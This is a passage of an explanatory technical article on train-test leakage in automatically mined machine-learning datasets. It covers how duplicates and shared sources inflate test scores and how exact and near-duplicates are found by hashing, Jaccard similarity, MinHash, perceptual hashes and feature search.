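# Preventing train-test leakage in automatically mined machine-learning datasets

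## How copies and shared sources enter mined datasets

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects a dataset, such as labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Labelling by hand is expensive, so many datasets are mined, meaning that a program gathers the examples, and often the labels, from existing material such as code repositories, websites, archives or older datasets.

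Before training, the developer splits the dataset, putting most examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and holding others back as a test set. Developers often also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. Train-test leakage is any dependence between training and test examples that raises the test score above what the model would reach on new cases of the intended use. The part of the score that comes from leakage is called inflation. Mined data is prone to leakage because it contains many copies and many different examples from the same source.

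### What a test score estimates

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new cases. The average score on a test set, such as the share of examples the model gets right, estimates the average over all future cases only if the training and test examples are independent draws from the population of cases the model will be used on. Loosely, knowing the training set should not help anyone guess what is in the test set, beyond what it reveals about the population.

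*PhreshPhish* (2025), which describes a mined dataset of phishing websites, points out that most dataset builders assume their examples are independent and split them at random. But shuffling does not make examples independent. If two files hold the same photograph, a random split can still put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Whether copies belong in a test set depends on how the model will be used, and Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, makes this the first thing to settle. Programmers who use an autocompletion tool are typing new code. They paste copied files whole rather than retyping them, so a test of that tool should exclude copies. A tool that restores readable names in scrambled code will repeatedly encounter the same popular libraries, so copies are part of its normal input. Kapoor and Narayanan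 (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, apply the same condition to related examples. Two tissue images from one patient, one in training and one in test, are a leak if the claim concerns new patients, but they would be harmless if the model were only ever used on patients it was trained on.

### Where mining breaks independence

Code is the best-documented case, because programmers copy so much of it. GitHub, the site that supplies most code datasets, lets any user fork a project, which creates a complete second copy. People also paste single files and whole libraries from one project into another. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a study by Lopes and colleagues of 4.5 million GitHub projects with 428 million files, which found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of files created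 earlier. Removing forks and identical files does not solve the problem. Allamanis measured ten code datasets whose builders had all taken steps against exact copies, and the share of surplus copies still ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, with the highest in Concode, a collection of Java methods. In a JavaScript collection, most of the remaining near-copies were different versions of one file, or configuration files that differed mainly in their values.

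Leakage in code datasets can also come from functions that are related but not copies. Some datasets for training models to detect security flaws take their labels from commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project's history. If a commit fixes a flaw, the function before the commit is labelled "vulnerable" and the function after it "safe". *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a commit in QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, that fixes the same flaw in several functions in the same way. A random split had scattered those functions across the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on one of them has a strong hint about the others because, as *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) notes, such functions share the flaw's root cause, its type and much of the surrounding code. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models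 for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes another variant, in which the repaired function is in the training set and its earlier, vulnerable version is in the test set.

Web images repeat because people repost them and search engines return the reposts. Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, studied a public archive of 165,769 photographs collected by entering 1,824 cheese names into an image search. The same file turned up under two filenames in one folder, and the same picture turned up at two resolutions under two different cheeses. When they split each folder at random by filename, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. Their model got 43.8% of those images right and 28.7% of the rest. Some of that 15.1-point gap may have other causes, since widely reposted pictures could be easier.

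CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard tests of image recognition, are samples from about 80 million small pictures that a program collected through image search engines. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) compared every test image with the most similar training images and inspected the closest pairs by eye. Of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, 891 had a duplicate in the training set. Most of these were the same photo with altered colour, position or scale, which a search for identical pixels would miss.

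Finally, copies enter when builders extend older collections. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, audited Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings for image captions that developers use to train automatic caption graders. Within each collection, the overlap between training and test sets is small, at 2.2% in Spica and zero in the other two. But the collections appeared one after another and draw on shared images. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and Nebula's training set contains 50.2% of them. The answers are usually duplicated too. For 96.7% of the image-caption pairs shared by Spica's training set and the Polaris test set, the average human rating is the same. No team made an obvious mistake, and each had evaluated its own grader on test sets that its training data did not duplicate.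 The leakage occurs when later papers compare graders across the collections, which they routinely do.

### Kinds of duplicate and routes of leakage

Copies can be exact, near or semantic duplicates. Exact duplicates are identical once the builder has removed agreed superficial differences, such as spacing. Near-duplicates differ slightly, and whether a pair counts as near-duplicates depends on a similarity score and a chosen threshold. Semantic duplicates state the same problem in different words or code, and may have almost no text in common.

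It also matters where the copies fall, because the damage differs. Allamanis distinguishes three positions:

- Duplicates within the training set make the model give some examples more weight than others. They can waste its capacity, but they do not by themselves falsify the test.
- Duplicates within the test set make some test examples count several times. This can push the score up or down, depending on whether the repeated examples are easy.
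- Cross-set duplicates are test examples that have a copy in the training set. Here the model can answer from memory, so they tend to push the score up.

In CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler found 104 duplicates within the test set, in addition to the 891 between the test and training sets. They did not look for duplicates within the training set because they considered these not critical for comparing models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) covers all three kinds of duplicates in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and cites an earlier count of 797 validation images that also appear in the training set.

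Copying is one of three routes by which leakage gets into mined data. Another is a shared source, such as a repository, commit, patient, recording or website that several examples come from. This can cause leakage even without duplicate files. In ImageNet's "planetarium" class, for example, 68% of the validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The usual remedy is a group split, which assigns whole groups of related examples to one side of the train-test split, but this requires knowing the groups. Criminals often build many phishing sites from one ready-made kit, and *PhreshPhish* points out that the kit behind a given site is usually unknown. Roth (2026) observes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that random splitting destroys the structure that would reveal this kind of leak, because every group ends up on both sides and the inflated score looks like any other good score.

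The remaining route is through benchmarks, the published test sets that many teams use to compare their models. Because benchmarks are public, a program that mines the web or merges older datasets can include their items in new training data, as happened with the Polaris test samples in Spica. It also happens when language models are trained on mathematics, for which developers collect large sets of problems whose answers a program can check. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) identifies several such sets that include entire benchmarks, such as Omni-Math and HARP. Later datasets can inherit the contamination. According to *Tracing the Roots* (2026), two training sets took in Omni-Math directly, with leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%, and Caco-1.3M, a later set that incorporated both, inherited a rate of 37.95%. Splitting one's own dataset carefully does not prevent this leakage,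 because the test set belongs to somebody else. Removing benchmark items, and material close to them, from training data is called decontamination.

The leakage rate is the share of test examples that have a copy, or a member of the same group, in the training set. It depends on what counts as an example. In Polaris, the rate is 68.4% for individual human ratings but 32% for image-caption pairs, because the duplicated pairs are the ones that several people had rated. Zhang and colleagues report the 68.4% figure because the published scores are computed over ratings.

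### How often a random split separates copies

Suppose a dataset contains a cluster of v copies of one example, and a random split sends each example to the training set with probability k, independently of the others. All v copies land in training with probability k^v, and all land in the test set with probability (1 − k)^v. In every other case the cluster straddles the split, so the chance of that is

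1 − k^v − (1 − k)^v.

If a random split puts 60% of the data in training, the chance that a pair of copies ends up with one on each side is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16, or 48%. For a cluster of five copies, the chance that both sides get at least one is 1 − 0.078 − 0.010, or about 91%.

The leakage rate needs a slightly different calculation because it counts test examples, not clusters. A copy in the test set has no duplicate in training only if the other v − 1 copies also went to the test set, so it leaks with probability 1 − (1 − k)^(v − 1). For k = 0.6, the two quantities compare as follows.

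| Copies in the cluster | Chance that the cluster straddles the split | Chance that a given test copy has a twin in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 72% | 84% |
| 5 | 91% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.97% |

A larger training share makes a duplicated test example more likely to have a copy in training. With 80% of the data in training (k = 0.8), only 32% of duplicate pairs are split between training and test, mostly because so many pairs are entirely in training. But when one member of a pair is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in training. For Concode, where the average cluster has about six members, Allamanis expects a random 60:40 split to leave 77.8% of test examples with a near-copy in training.

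### How repeats bias an average

Repeats also distort the score by giving more weight to examples that occur more often. Let D be a test set with repeats, |D| the number of examples in it, and X the set of distinct examples. For each x in X, let f(x) be the model's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and c(x) the number of times x occurs in D. The reported score is the sum of c(x) × f(x) over X, divided by |D|.

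Now separate each count into one original and c(x) − 1 surplus copies. The originals contribute the sum of f(x), over |X| examples. The surplus copies contribute the sum of (c(x) − 1) × f(x), and there are |D| − |X| of them. If d = (|D| − |X|) / |D| is the surplus share of the dataset, then

score = (1 − d) × (mean over distinct examples) + d × (mean over surplus copies).

The second mean must be taken over the surplus copies, so its divisor is |D| − |X|. Suppose a test set has |D| = 100 examples, of which |X| = 80 are distinct, and the model gets 48 of the 80 distinct examples and 18 of the 20 surplus copies right. The means are 60% and 90%, and the score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%, which matches the 66 right answers out of 100. Dividing the 18 by |X| instead would give an incorrect score of 52.5%.

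So the repeats add six points in this example. If the model had failed on most of the repeated items, they would have lowered the score. The formula corrects only for how often each example is counted. If the model saw copies of those 80 distinct examples during training, the 60% is also too high, and reweighting the test set will not correct this.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan made the widest count of leakage by gathering reviews in which researchers had checked their own field's machine-learning papers for errors. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by May 2024, and Roth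 still cited 648 in May 2026.

These totals cover all types of leakage, including leakage in studies that had no test set, and many of the datasets were not mined. Of the 41 reviews, 15 report duplicates across the split or dependence between training and test samples. The reviewed papers were not a random sample of science, so the total of 648 does not show how common leakage is. The proportion of papers affected varies widely between fields. Dependence between training and test samples affected all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging and 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging.

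## Removing exact copies

Exact duplicates are the easiest copies to find, although comparing every pair of examples would be slow. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) extracted 1,251,421 function records for VulSpot, a dataset of security flaws in code, and checking every pair would take about 783 billion comparisons. Dataset builders instead compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, for each example. Identical examples have the same hash, so a program can find all the copies in one pass by looking for repeated hashes. The usual hash functions are MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. Two different examples could share a hash, but the chance of that happening by accident is negligible with these functions.

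The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as one example.
2. Normalise each example by removing superficial differences.
3. Compute a hash of the normalised example.
4. Keep one example per hash.
5. Decide what to do when copies have different labels.

### A worked example

These two C functions differ only in spacing:

```
int inc(int x){return x+1;}
int inc(int x) { return x + 1; }
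```

Real hashes are too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that adds up the characters' standard code numbers (a space is 32). The first function has three spaces and a total of 2,464. The second has eight spaces and a total of 2,624, so the program treats them as different examples. Without the spaces, both become `intinc(intx){returnx+1;}` and total 2,368, so the program treats them as copies and keeps one. The toy hash is poor because it gives `1+x` and `x+1` the same total. Real hash functions also depend on the order of the characters, and any change produces an unrelated value.

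Stripping spaces is safe for most C code but not for Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. Two Python functions that behave differently could then have the same hash.

Dataset builders disagree about which differences between functions are superficial. Ding and colleagues removed only whitespace when they built the vulnerability dataset PrimeVul, and Ouchebara and Dupont did the same. In *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (2026), Viszkok and Hegedűs also removed comments from JsVul, a JavaScript dataset, and ran two standard tools that rewrite code in a uniform style. Their final pass for duplicates then cut the dataset from 28,269 functions to 21,901. *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (2018) describes a stricter rule, which drops a function if either its sequence of tokens (the keywords,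 operators and other units of code) or a set of features extracted during compilation matches another function's. This process left only about 10.8% of the functions collected.

The number of exact copies also depends on what counts as one example. In D2A, another vulnerability dataset, the labels come from an automatic code checker that flags individual lines. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) converted D2A's entries into functions, as developers of function-level detectors need to. A function with several flagged lines then appeared several times, and over 94% of the resulting examples were exact copies apart from layout and comments.

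VulSpot and JsVul keep the copy with the earliest publication date. Both datasets offer splits that train on older flaws and test on newer ones, so keeping the latest copy could put old code in a test set meant for new code.

### File hashes and content hashes

Hashing finds copies only of whatever the builder hashed, which may not be what the model receives. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how much this can matter, through an audit of ten benchmarks in which a model classifies malicious software from a picture of it. To make most of these pictures, a program treats each byte of a file as a shade of grey from 0 to 255 and wraps the sequence into rows. The model typically has to name the malware's family, the group of programs that share its code base. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies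 of 97–99%.

Builders of benchmarks that represent programs as pictures usually remove duplicates by hashing each program file. But two Android apps can differ only in their signing certificate and version number. The pictures show only executable code, so these two apps have different file hashes but identical pictures. Larson and Leach therefore hashed the pixels of each picture.

In MalNet-Tiny, a benchmark of 87,430 images of Android apps, no file hash occurs twice, so removing duplicate files removes nothing. Yet 14.9% of the test images are pixel-identical to a training image. Three other benchmarks, each with over a million images, also have no repeated file hashes, but 13.1% to 14.4% of their test images are pixel-identical to a training image.

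Converting programs to images can itself create copies. Virus-MNIST shows only the first kilobyte of each program, which many programs share, and 35.7% of its images have an exact copy. Dumpware10 shows the memory a program occupies while running, and has no exact copies. MaleX has two images of each program. Exact copies exist for 13.3% of the ordinary byte images and 6.4% of the images that encode how often each pair of bytes occurs. Both sets show the same programs, so a dataset builder can learn the duplication rate only by hashing the images after conversion.

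File hashing sometimes works as well as content hashing. On AndroDex, a set of Android apps, the two methods remove the same 26% of the images. But both leave near-duplicates behind. In a random split, 44.3% of the test images have an exact or near copy in the training set, and hashing catches only 32.3 percentage points of that.

### What the copies were worth

Larson and Leach then retrained image classifiers on the seven benchmarks small enough for repeated runs. They compared an ordinary random split with one made after removing both exact copies and near-duplicates. They found the near-duplicates with a perceptual hash (a fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little), so the losses below are not due to exact copies alone. The figures are for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 95% intervals on the losses.

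| Benchmark | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 ± 2.23 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| MaleVis | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| AndroDex | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Dumpware10 | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| Malimg | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 ± 0.57 |

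Two other network designs gave similar results, although on AndroDex only ResNet-50's loss was clearly above zero.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could itself lower accuracy. Larson and Leach tested this by keeping the duplicate-free test set fixed and discarding every candidate training image that resembled a test image. From the rest, they drew training sets of equal size, some with duplicates and some without. The sets with duplicates were never significantly better, and at full size they were worse on three of the five benchmarks that had lost accuracy, by 4.73 points on MaleVis. Training on all the remaining images, up to 2.3 times as many, gave accuracies within 1.3 points of those from the duplicate-free training set. So extra copies of training images do not improve accuracy on new images, and the smaller training set does not explain the losses.

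Removing duplicates also changes the mix of families in the test set, because some families contain far more copies than others. In MaleVis, the largest class grew from 12.9% of the test images to 29.4%. But macro-F1, which gives every family equal weight, also fell on the same five benchmarks. Larson and Leach also compared test images with and without a copy in training, using a single trained model and adjusting for family. On MalNet-Tiny, the model scored 20.75 points lower on images without a copy. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, since a program that resembles no other member of its family is probably harder to classify.

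A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores much. In random splits of Malimg, about 33% of test images have an exact or near copy in training, yet removing the duplicates lowers the score by less than a point, probably because the task is easy. A method without a neural network reaches 98.4% on thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, and memorizing training images can add little when a model already classifies 99% of new images correctly. Dumpware10, where 14.6% of test images have a near copy, also shows no significant drop when the duplicates are removed.

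### Merging datasets

Many teams that build vulnerability datasets find commits through the same public catalogues of known flaws, so two teams working separately will collect many of the same functions. Merging their datasets then creates copies even if neither had any.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, examined seven such datasets, treating each example as a pair: a vulnerable function and its fixed version. They ignored whitespace and removed three kinds of duplicate, which reduced 304,726 pairs to 100,745:

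- Complete duplicates, where the same pair occurs more than once (22,767 pairs removed).
- Self-identical pairs, where the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions are the same (180,241).
- Cross-matched conflicts, where the vulnerable function in one pair is the fixed function in another (973).

In the table, each percentage is a share of the pairs left after the step before.

| Dataset | Pairs at start | Complete duplicates | Self-identical | Conflicts | Pairs left |
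|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,635 | 0.08% | 94.36% | 3.30% | 10,281 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42,063 |
| CVEfixes | 41,829 | 53.99% | 7.89% | 2.78% | 17,235 |
| DiverseVul | 14,484 | 0.06% | 3.47% | 0.07% | 13,964 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,743 | 0% | 3.12% | 1.03% | 11,260 |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4,704 |
| SafeCoder | 1,268 | 1.26% | 1.03% | 0.08% | 1,238 |

The overall reduction of two thirds comes entirely from cleaning each dataset separately, before any merging. BigVul's self-identical pairs account for 87% of it, because BigVul includes every function in a file that a fix touched, and most of those functions did not change. The other six datasets together shrink by 22%, and nearly all of that reduction is in CVEfixes.

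Li and colleagues measured the overlap between datasets separately. DiverseVul contains 69.8% of PrimeVul's pairs, as expected, since Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul partly from DiverseVul. Anyone who trains on DiverseVul and tests on PrimeVul would be testing mostly on training data. VulnPatchPairs shares less than 1% of its pairs with any of the others.

The data for VulRepair, a model that repairs flawed code, combines BigVul and CVEfixes without removing the overlap between the training and test sets. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found that 796 of its 1,615 distinct test examples were also in the training set, a leakage rate of 49%.

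Even that count was too low, because each input starts with a code for the type of flaw, and the two parent datasets sometimes give the same function different codes. In some cases, this is because the official database had changed its entry. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the code, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595 distinct test examples, or 58%. Hashing the model's exact input would miss these copies because the input includes the code. A builder should hash the input without any part that can vary while the problem and its answer stay the same.

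### Copies with different labels

The label should not be part of the hash, because two copies with different labels would then get different hashes and both stay in the dataset. *CCISolver* (2025), which describes a dataset of code comments that may no longer match their code, leaves the label out because some labels are wrong.

Croft and colleagues measured how often identical functions had contradictory labels. This affected fewer than 1% of the entries in BigVul and Devign, but 47% in D2A. The causes differed by dataset. BigVul labels functions that a fix left unchanged as safe, but developers sometimes find a flaw in one of them later. In Devign, the same fix can appear on several branches of a project while the dataset builder recognises it on only one. D2A's code checker gives the same warning at many commits in a project's history, and each label depends on whether that commit edited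 the flagged line.

Merging datasets adds more contradictory labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) combined BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and found 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable. Of these, 2,707 were also labelled "non-vulnerable", and in 2,210 cases the conflicting labels came from different datasets.

Dataset builders resolve such conflicts in different ways. Viszkok and Hegedűs keep the label "vulnerable" because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flaw. Ouchebara and Dupont keep the earliest copy and flag the conflict so that users can decide. These conflicts affect 4,682 of VulSpot's 503,332 functions.

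*APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a dataset of malware labelled with the hacking group behind it, calculates G = 1 − Σp² for each set of identical files, where p is the share of the copies that have a given label. If G is at most 0.2, it keeps the majority label; otherwise, the label becomes "unknown". With nine copies against one, G is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, so the majority label is kept. With four against one, G is 0.32, so the label becomes "unknown".

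Zhang and Chen used the most expensive method, in which AI agents ran the code to see whether the flaw could be triggered. Auditing all 35,849 entries labelled vulnerable cost about $60,000. They removed only byte-for-byte copies from the final dataset, so two functions that differ just in a comment or an indent can both remain.

Sometimes identical copies have different labels and both labels are correct. In MaleX, 17,317 images belong to groups of pixel-identical images that include both malware and harmless programs. The images omit whatever distinguishes those programs, so no rule for choosing a label can recover it. Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, has a similar problem with helper functions that are dangerous only when another function passes them certain values. To classify these functions, a model would also need to see the calling code.

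Contradictory labels can ruin training. Croft and colleagues trained a vulnerability detector on D2A and measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The detector scored 0 with the conflicting entries left in and 0.748 without them. But the 0.748 is inflated, because copies with matching labels were still in both the training and test sets. In a separate test on the conflict-free data, removing duplicates and near-duplicates shared between the two sets cut the score from 0.774 to 0.141.

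Copies that have different labels in the training and test sets can also lower a score, since a model that has memorised the training label will get the test copy wrong. *CÆNL* (2026) reports five images that appear in both the training and validation sets, all with conflicting labels. Excluding these five from the 5,000 validation images changed none of the paper's six test decisions.

### One changed character

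Exact matching misses a near-copy if even one character still differs after normalisation. Renaming `x` to `n` in the function above changes its toy hash from 2,368 to 2,348. A real hash would change completely, so comparing hashes would not show that the two functions are nearly the same.

The problem is worst for checks that hash one long string per example. *MHRC-Bench* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can fill in missing code in hardware designs, uses such a check to keep training files out of the test set. It joins the code before the gap, the correct answer and the code after the gap into one string, standardises the line endings, computes a SHA-1 hash, and discards any test example whose hash occurs in the training data. Because the parts are joined, the check can recognise a file that appears in both sets with the gap in a different place, but it misses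 the copy if even a date in a comment at the top of the file has changed.

Exact matching is more likely to miss a copy of a longer string, because there are more places where the two can differ. Suppose each line of a copied file has a 1% chance of having changed, independently of the others. A ten-line function then still matches with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. For a 500-line file, the probability is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Besides hashing, Zou and colleagues keep each repository entirely on one side of the split, but lightly edited files copied between repositories can still end up on both sides.

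Removing exact copies can leave many near-duplicates behind. After removing exact copies from VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont searched its 283,361 C and C++ functions for near-duplicates and found that 46,708, about one in six, closely resembled at least one other function. In MaleVis, only 5.1% of the test images have an exact copy in the training set, but 50.6% have an exact or near copy.

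## Finding near-duplicates

To find near-duplicates, a dataset builder needs a similarity measure, a threshold, a way to find similar pairs without comparing every example with every other, and a rule for turning those pairs into groups.

### Comparing sets of tokens

For code and text, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity. It treats each example as a set of tokens and divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

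J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Suppose a piece of code has the tokens A = {`total`, `price`, `tax`, `0`}, and a copy has B = {`total`, `price`, `rate`, `0`} because somebody renamed a variable. The sets share three of the five distinct tokens, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

A single renaming matters this much only because the sets are so small. Renaming m of a file's n distinct tokens gives a similarity of (n − m)/(n + m) with the original. For 40 tokens and one renaming, that is 39/41, or about 0.95. The similarity stays at 0.8 or more as long as m is at most n/9.

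The detector that Allamanis used for the code datasets described earlier applies Jaccard similarity to whole files. It is a simplified version of a tool for finding copied code that Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015) presented in *SourcererCC*. It works as follows:

1. Split each file into tokens and keep only the identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and the literals (numbers and quoted strings).
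2. Leave out files with fewer than 20 identifiers.
3. Store the tokens of each file both as a set and as a multiset, which also records how often each token occurs.
4. Count two files as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

For multisets, the usual formula takes the smaller and larger of the two counts for each token, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose two files use only the tokens in A. The first has `total` three times, `price` twice and the others once, while the second has `price` six times and the others once. The files are identical as sets, but their similarity as multisets is (1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/(3 + 6 + 1 + 1) = 5/11, or about 0.45, so the detector would not match them.

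Allamanis started from SourcererCC's default thresholds, experimented on a collection of C# code, and found that the results were not very sensitive to the exact values. The detector ignores layout, comments, keywords, operators and token order, so it still detects reformatted or rearranged copies. But it misses copies in which most names have changed, and it will not find semantic duplicates, which may share hardly any tokens. It can also match files that behave differently, because a change such as replacing `<` with `<=` can fix a security flaw without changing any identifier or literal.

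Ignoring order is riskier for prose. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their similarity is 1. *Finding Similar Items* (2011), a textbook chapter on this problem, describes a remedy called shingling, which uses short overlapping runs of text as the tokens. With runs of two words, the sentences share three of their five distinct tokens ("the dog", "bit the" and "the man"), so their similarity falls to 0.6.

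### Avoiding the comparison of all pairs

Allamanis's detector compares all pairs of files. It took five hours to process 112,000 JavaScript files on a 16-core machine. Because n files form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, ten times as many files would take about a hundred times as long, or about three weeks.

SourcererCC uses an inverted index, a table that lists the blocks of code containing each token, to avoid most comparisons. The program compares two blocks only if they share an indexed token, and it does not need to index every token. Suppose two blocks of ten different tokens count as copies only if they share at least eight. Each block then has at most two tokens that the other lacks. If the program sorts the tokens of every block in the same order and indexes only the first three, any two matching blocks must share at least one indexed token. *SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* (2016) also describes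 how the program tracks the highest and lowest similarity still possible during each comparison and stops as soon as either shows whether the blocks match. With these shortcuts, Sajnani and colleagues could search 250 million lines of code on a standard workstation.

Another approach, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, examines very few pairs, with a small risk of missing some near-duplicates. MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers, each of which is the smallest result of applying a hash function to every token in the set. When two sets are compared, every distinct token in them is equally likely to produce the smallest value, and the sets have the same minimum exactly when the token that produces it is in both. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of different tokens, which is the Jaccard similarity. For A and B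 above, the minima match if the smallest value comes from `total`, `price` or `0`, and differ if it comes from `tax` or `rate`, so the chance is 3/5.

Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each example a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates their similarity, with a standard error of 0.04 when the true value is 0.8.

Signatures make each comparison fast but don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing reduces that number by splitting each signature into b bands of r numbers and hashing each band into a bucket. Two examples become a candidate pair if they land in the same bucket for at least one band. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on mining large datasets, notes that a well-designed scheme examines only a small fraction of the pairs but misses some similar ones.

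The size of that price follows from four steps, for a pair with similarity s:

1. The signatures agree at any given position with probability s.
2. They agree on all r numbers in a band with probability s^r.
3. They fail to agree on a band with probability 1 − s^r, and on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. So the pair becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with similarity 0.8 matches in a given band with probability s^r = 0.328. The chance that it matches in none of the 20 bands is 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. The table compares this split with another split of the same 100 numbers.

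| Similarity of the pair | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.9999 | 0.986 |

Longer bands produce far fewer useless candidates, but here they would miss about a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Shorter bands are usually better because the program can calculate the real similarity of every candidate and discard the ones below the threshold. This takes extra time, but the program can't recover a pair that never becomes a candidate. Shorter bands still avoid most of the comparisons. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, and if every pair had a similarity of 0.1, only about 100 million would become candidates.

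### Perceptual hashes for images

For images, the method that needs the least computation is a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture does. Leis and Ma used two kinds of 64-bit hash on their cheese photographs. A difference hash shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey pixels and records whether each pixel is darker or brighter than the next one in the row, which gives eight bits per row. An average hash compares each pixel of a shrunken picture with the picture's mean brightness. The distance between two hashes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their bits differ.

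Suppose part of an image row has the brightness values 10, 40, 30 and 60. From left to right, the values rise, fall and rise, so the difference hash, which records a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, is 101. Adding 20 to every pixel leaves the hash unchanged. Mirroring the row gives 60, 30, 40, 10 and the hash 010, in which every bit is different. Perceptual hashes tolerate resizing, recompression and uniform changes in brightness, but a mirrored copy's hash can be as different from the original's as an unrelated picture's.

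Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, tried this on 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each point was above or below the median brightness, giving a 4,096-bit hash. They counted pairs that differed by at most 100 bits as duplicates. This method found 56,051 pairs, including 44,727 with identical hashes. They found another 62,436 duplicate pairs by adapting the method to particular datasets and by tracing overlaps between datasets by hand, so the standard hash had missed more than half of the known duplicate pairs. The hash can miss duplicates when a scan has been rotated, flipped, cropped or padded, or when the same scan is loaded with different software settings.

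Perceptual hashes can also match far too many images. If the bits were random, two unrelated images would differ in about 32 of 64 bits. Medical scans of one body part differ in far fewer, because they show the same anatomy in nearly the same position. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a 64-bit difference hash on a set of chest X-rays in which file and pixel comparisons had found no duplicates. With a threshold of five bits, a common default, the hash matched 93% of the test images to a training image.

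They switched to correlating the pixels directly. The program shrinks each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtracts the mean, and scales the result to a standard length. Multiplying two such images pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a correlation between −1 and 1. This measure also ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast, but it uses much more detail than 64 bits can hold.

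### Searching a network's feature space

Some copies differ too much in their pixels for either method to catch. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which models must classify by document type, such as letter or invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) counted two kinds of near-duplicate: separate scans of the same page, and pages that use the same form with different details filled in. Perceptual hashes often miss the first kind because of scanner noise and distortion, and they miss the second because the filled-in text changes the image.

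An alternative is to compare features, the lists of numbers that a trained neural network produces from images. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, even if one has been cropped or recoloured. Larson and Leach used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to convert each page into 512 numbers. For every test page, they retrieved the ten training pages whose features were closest in direction.

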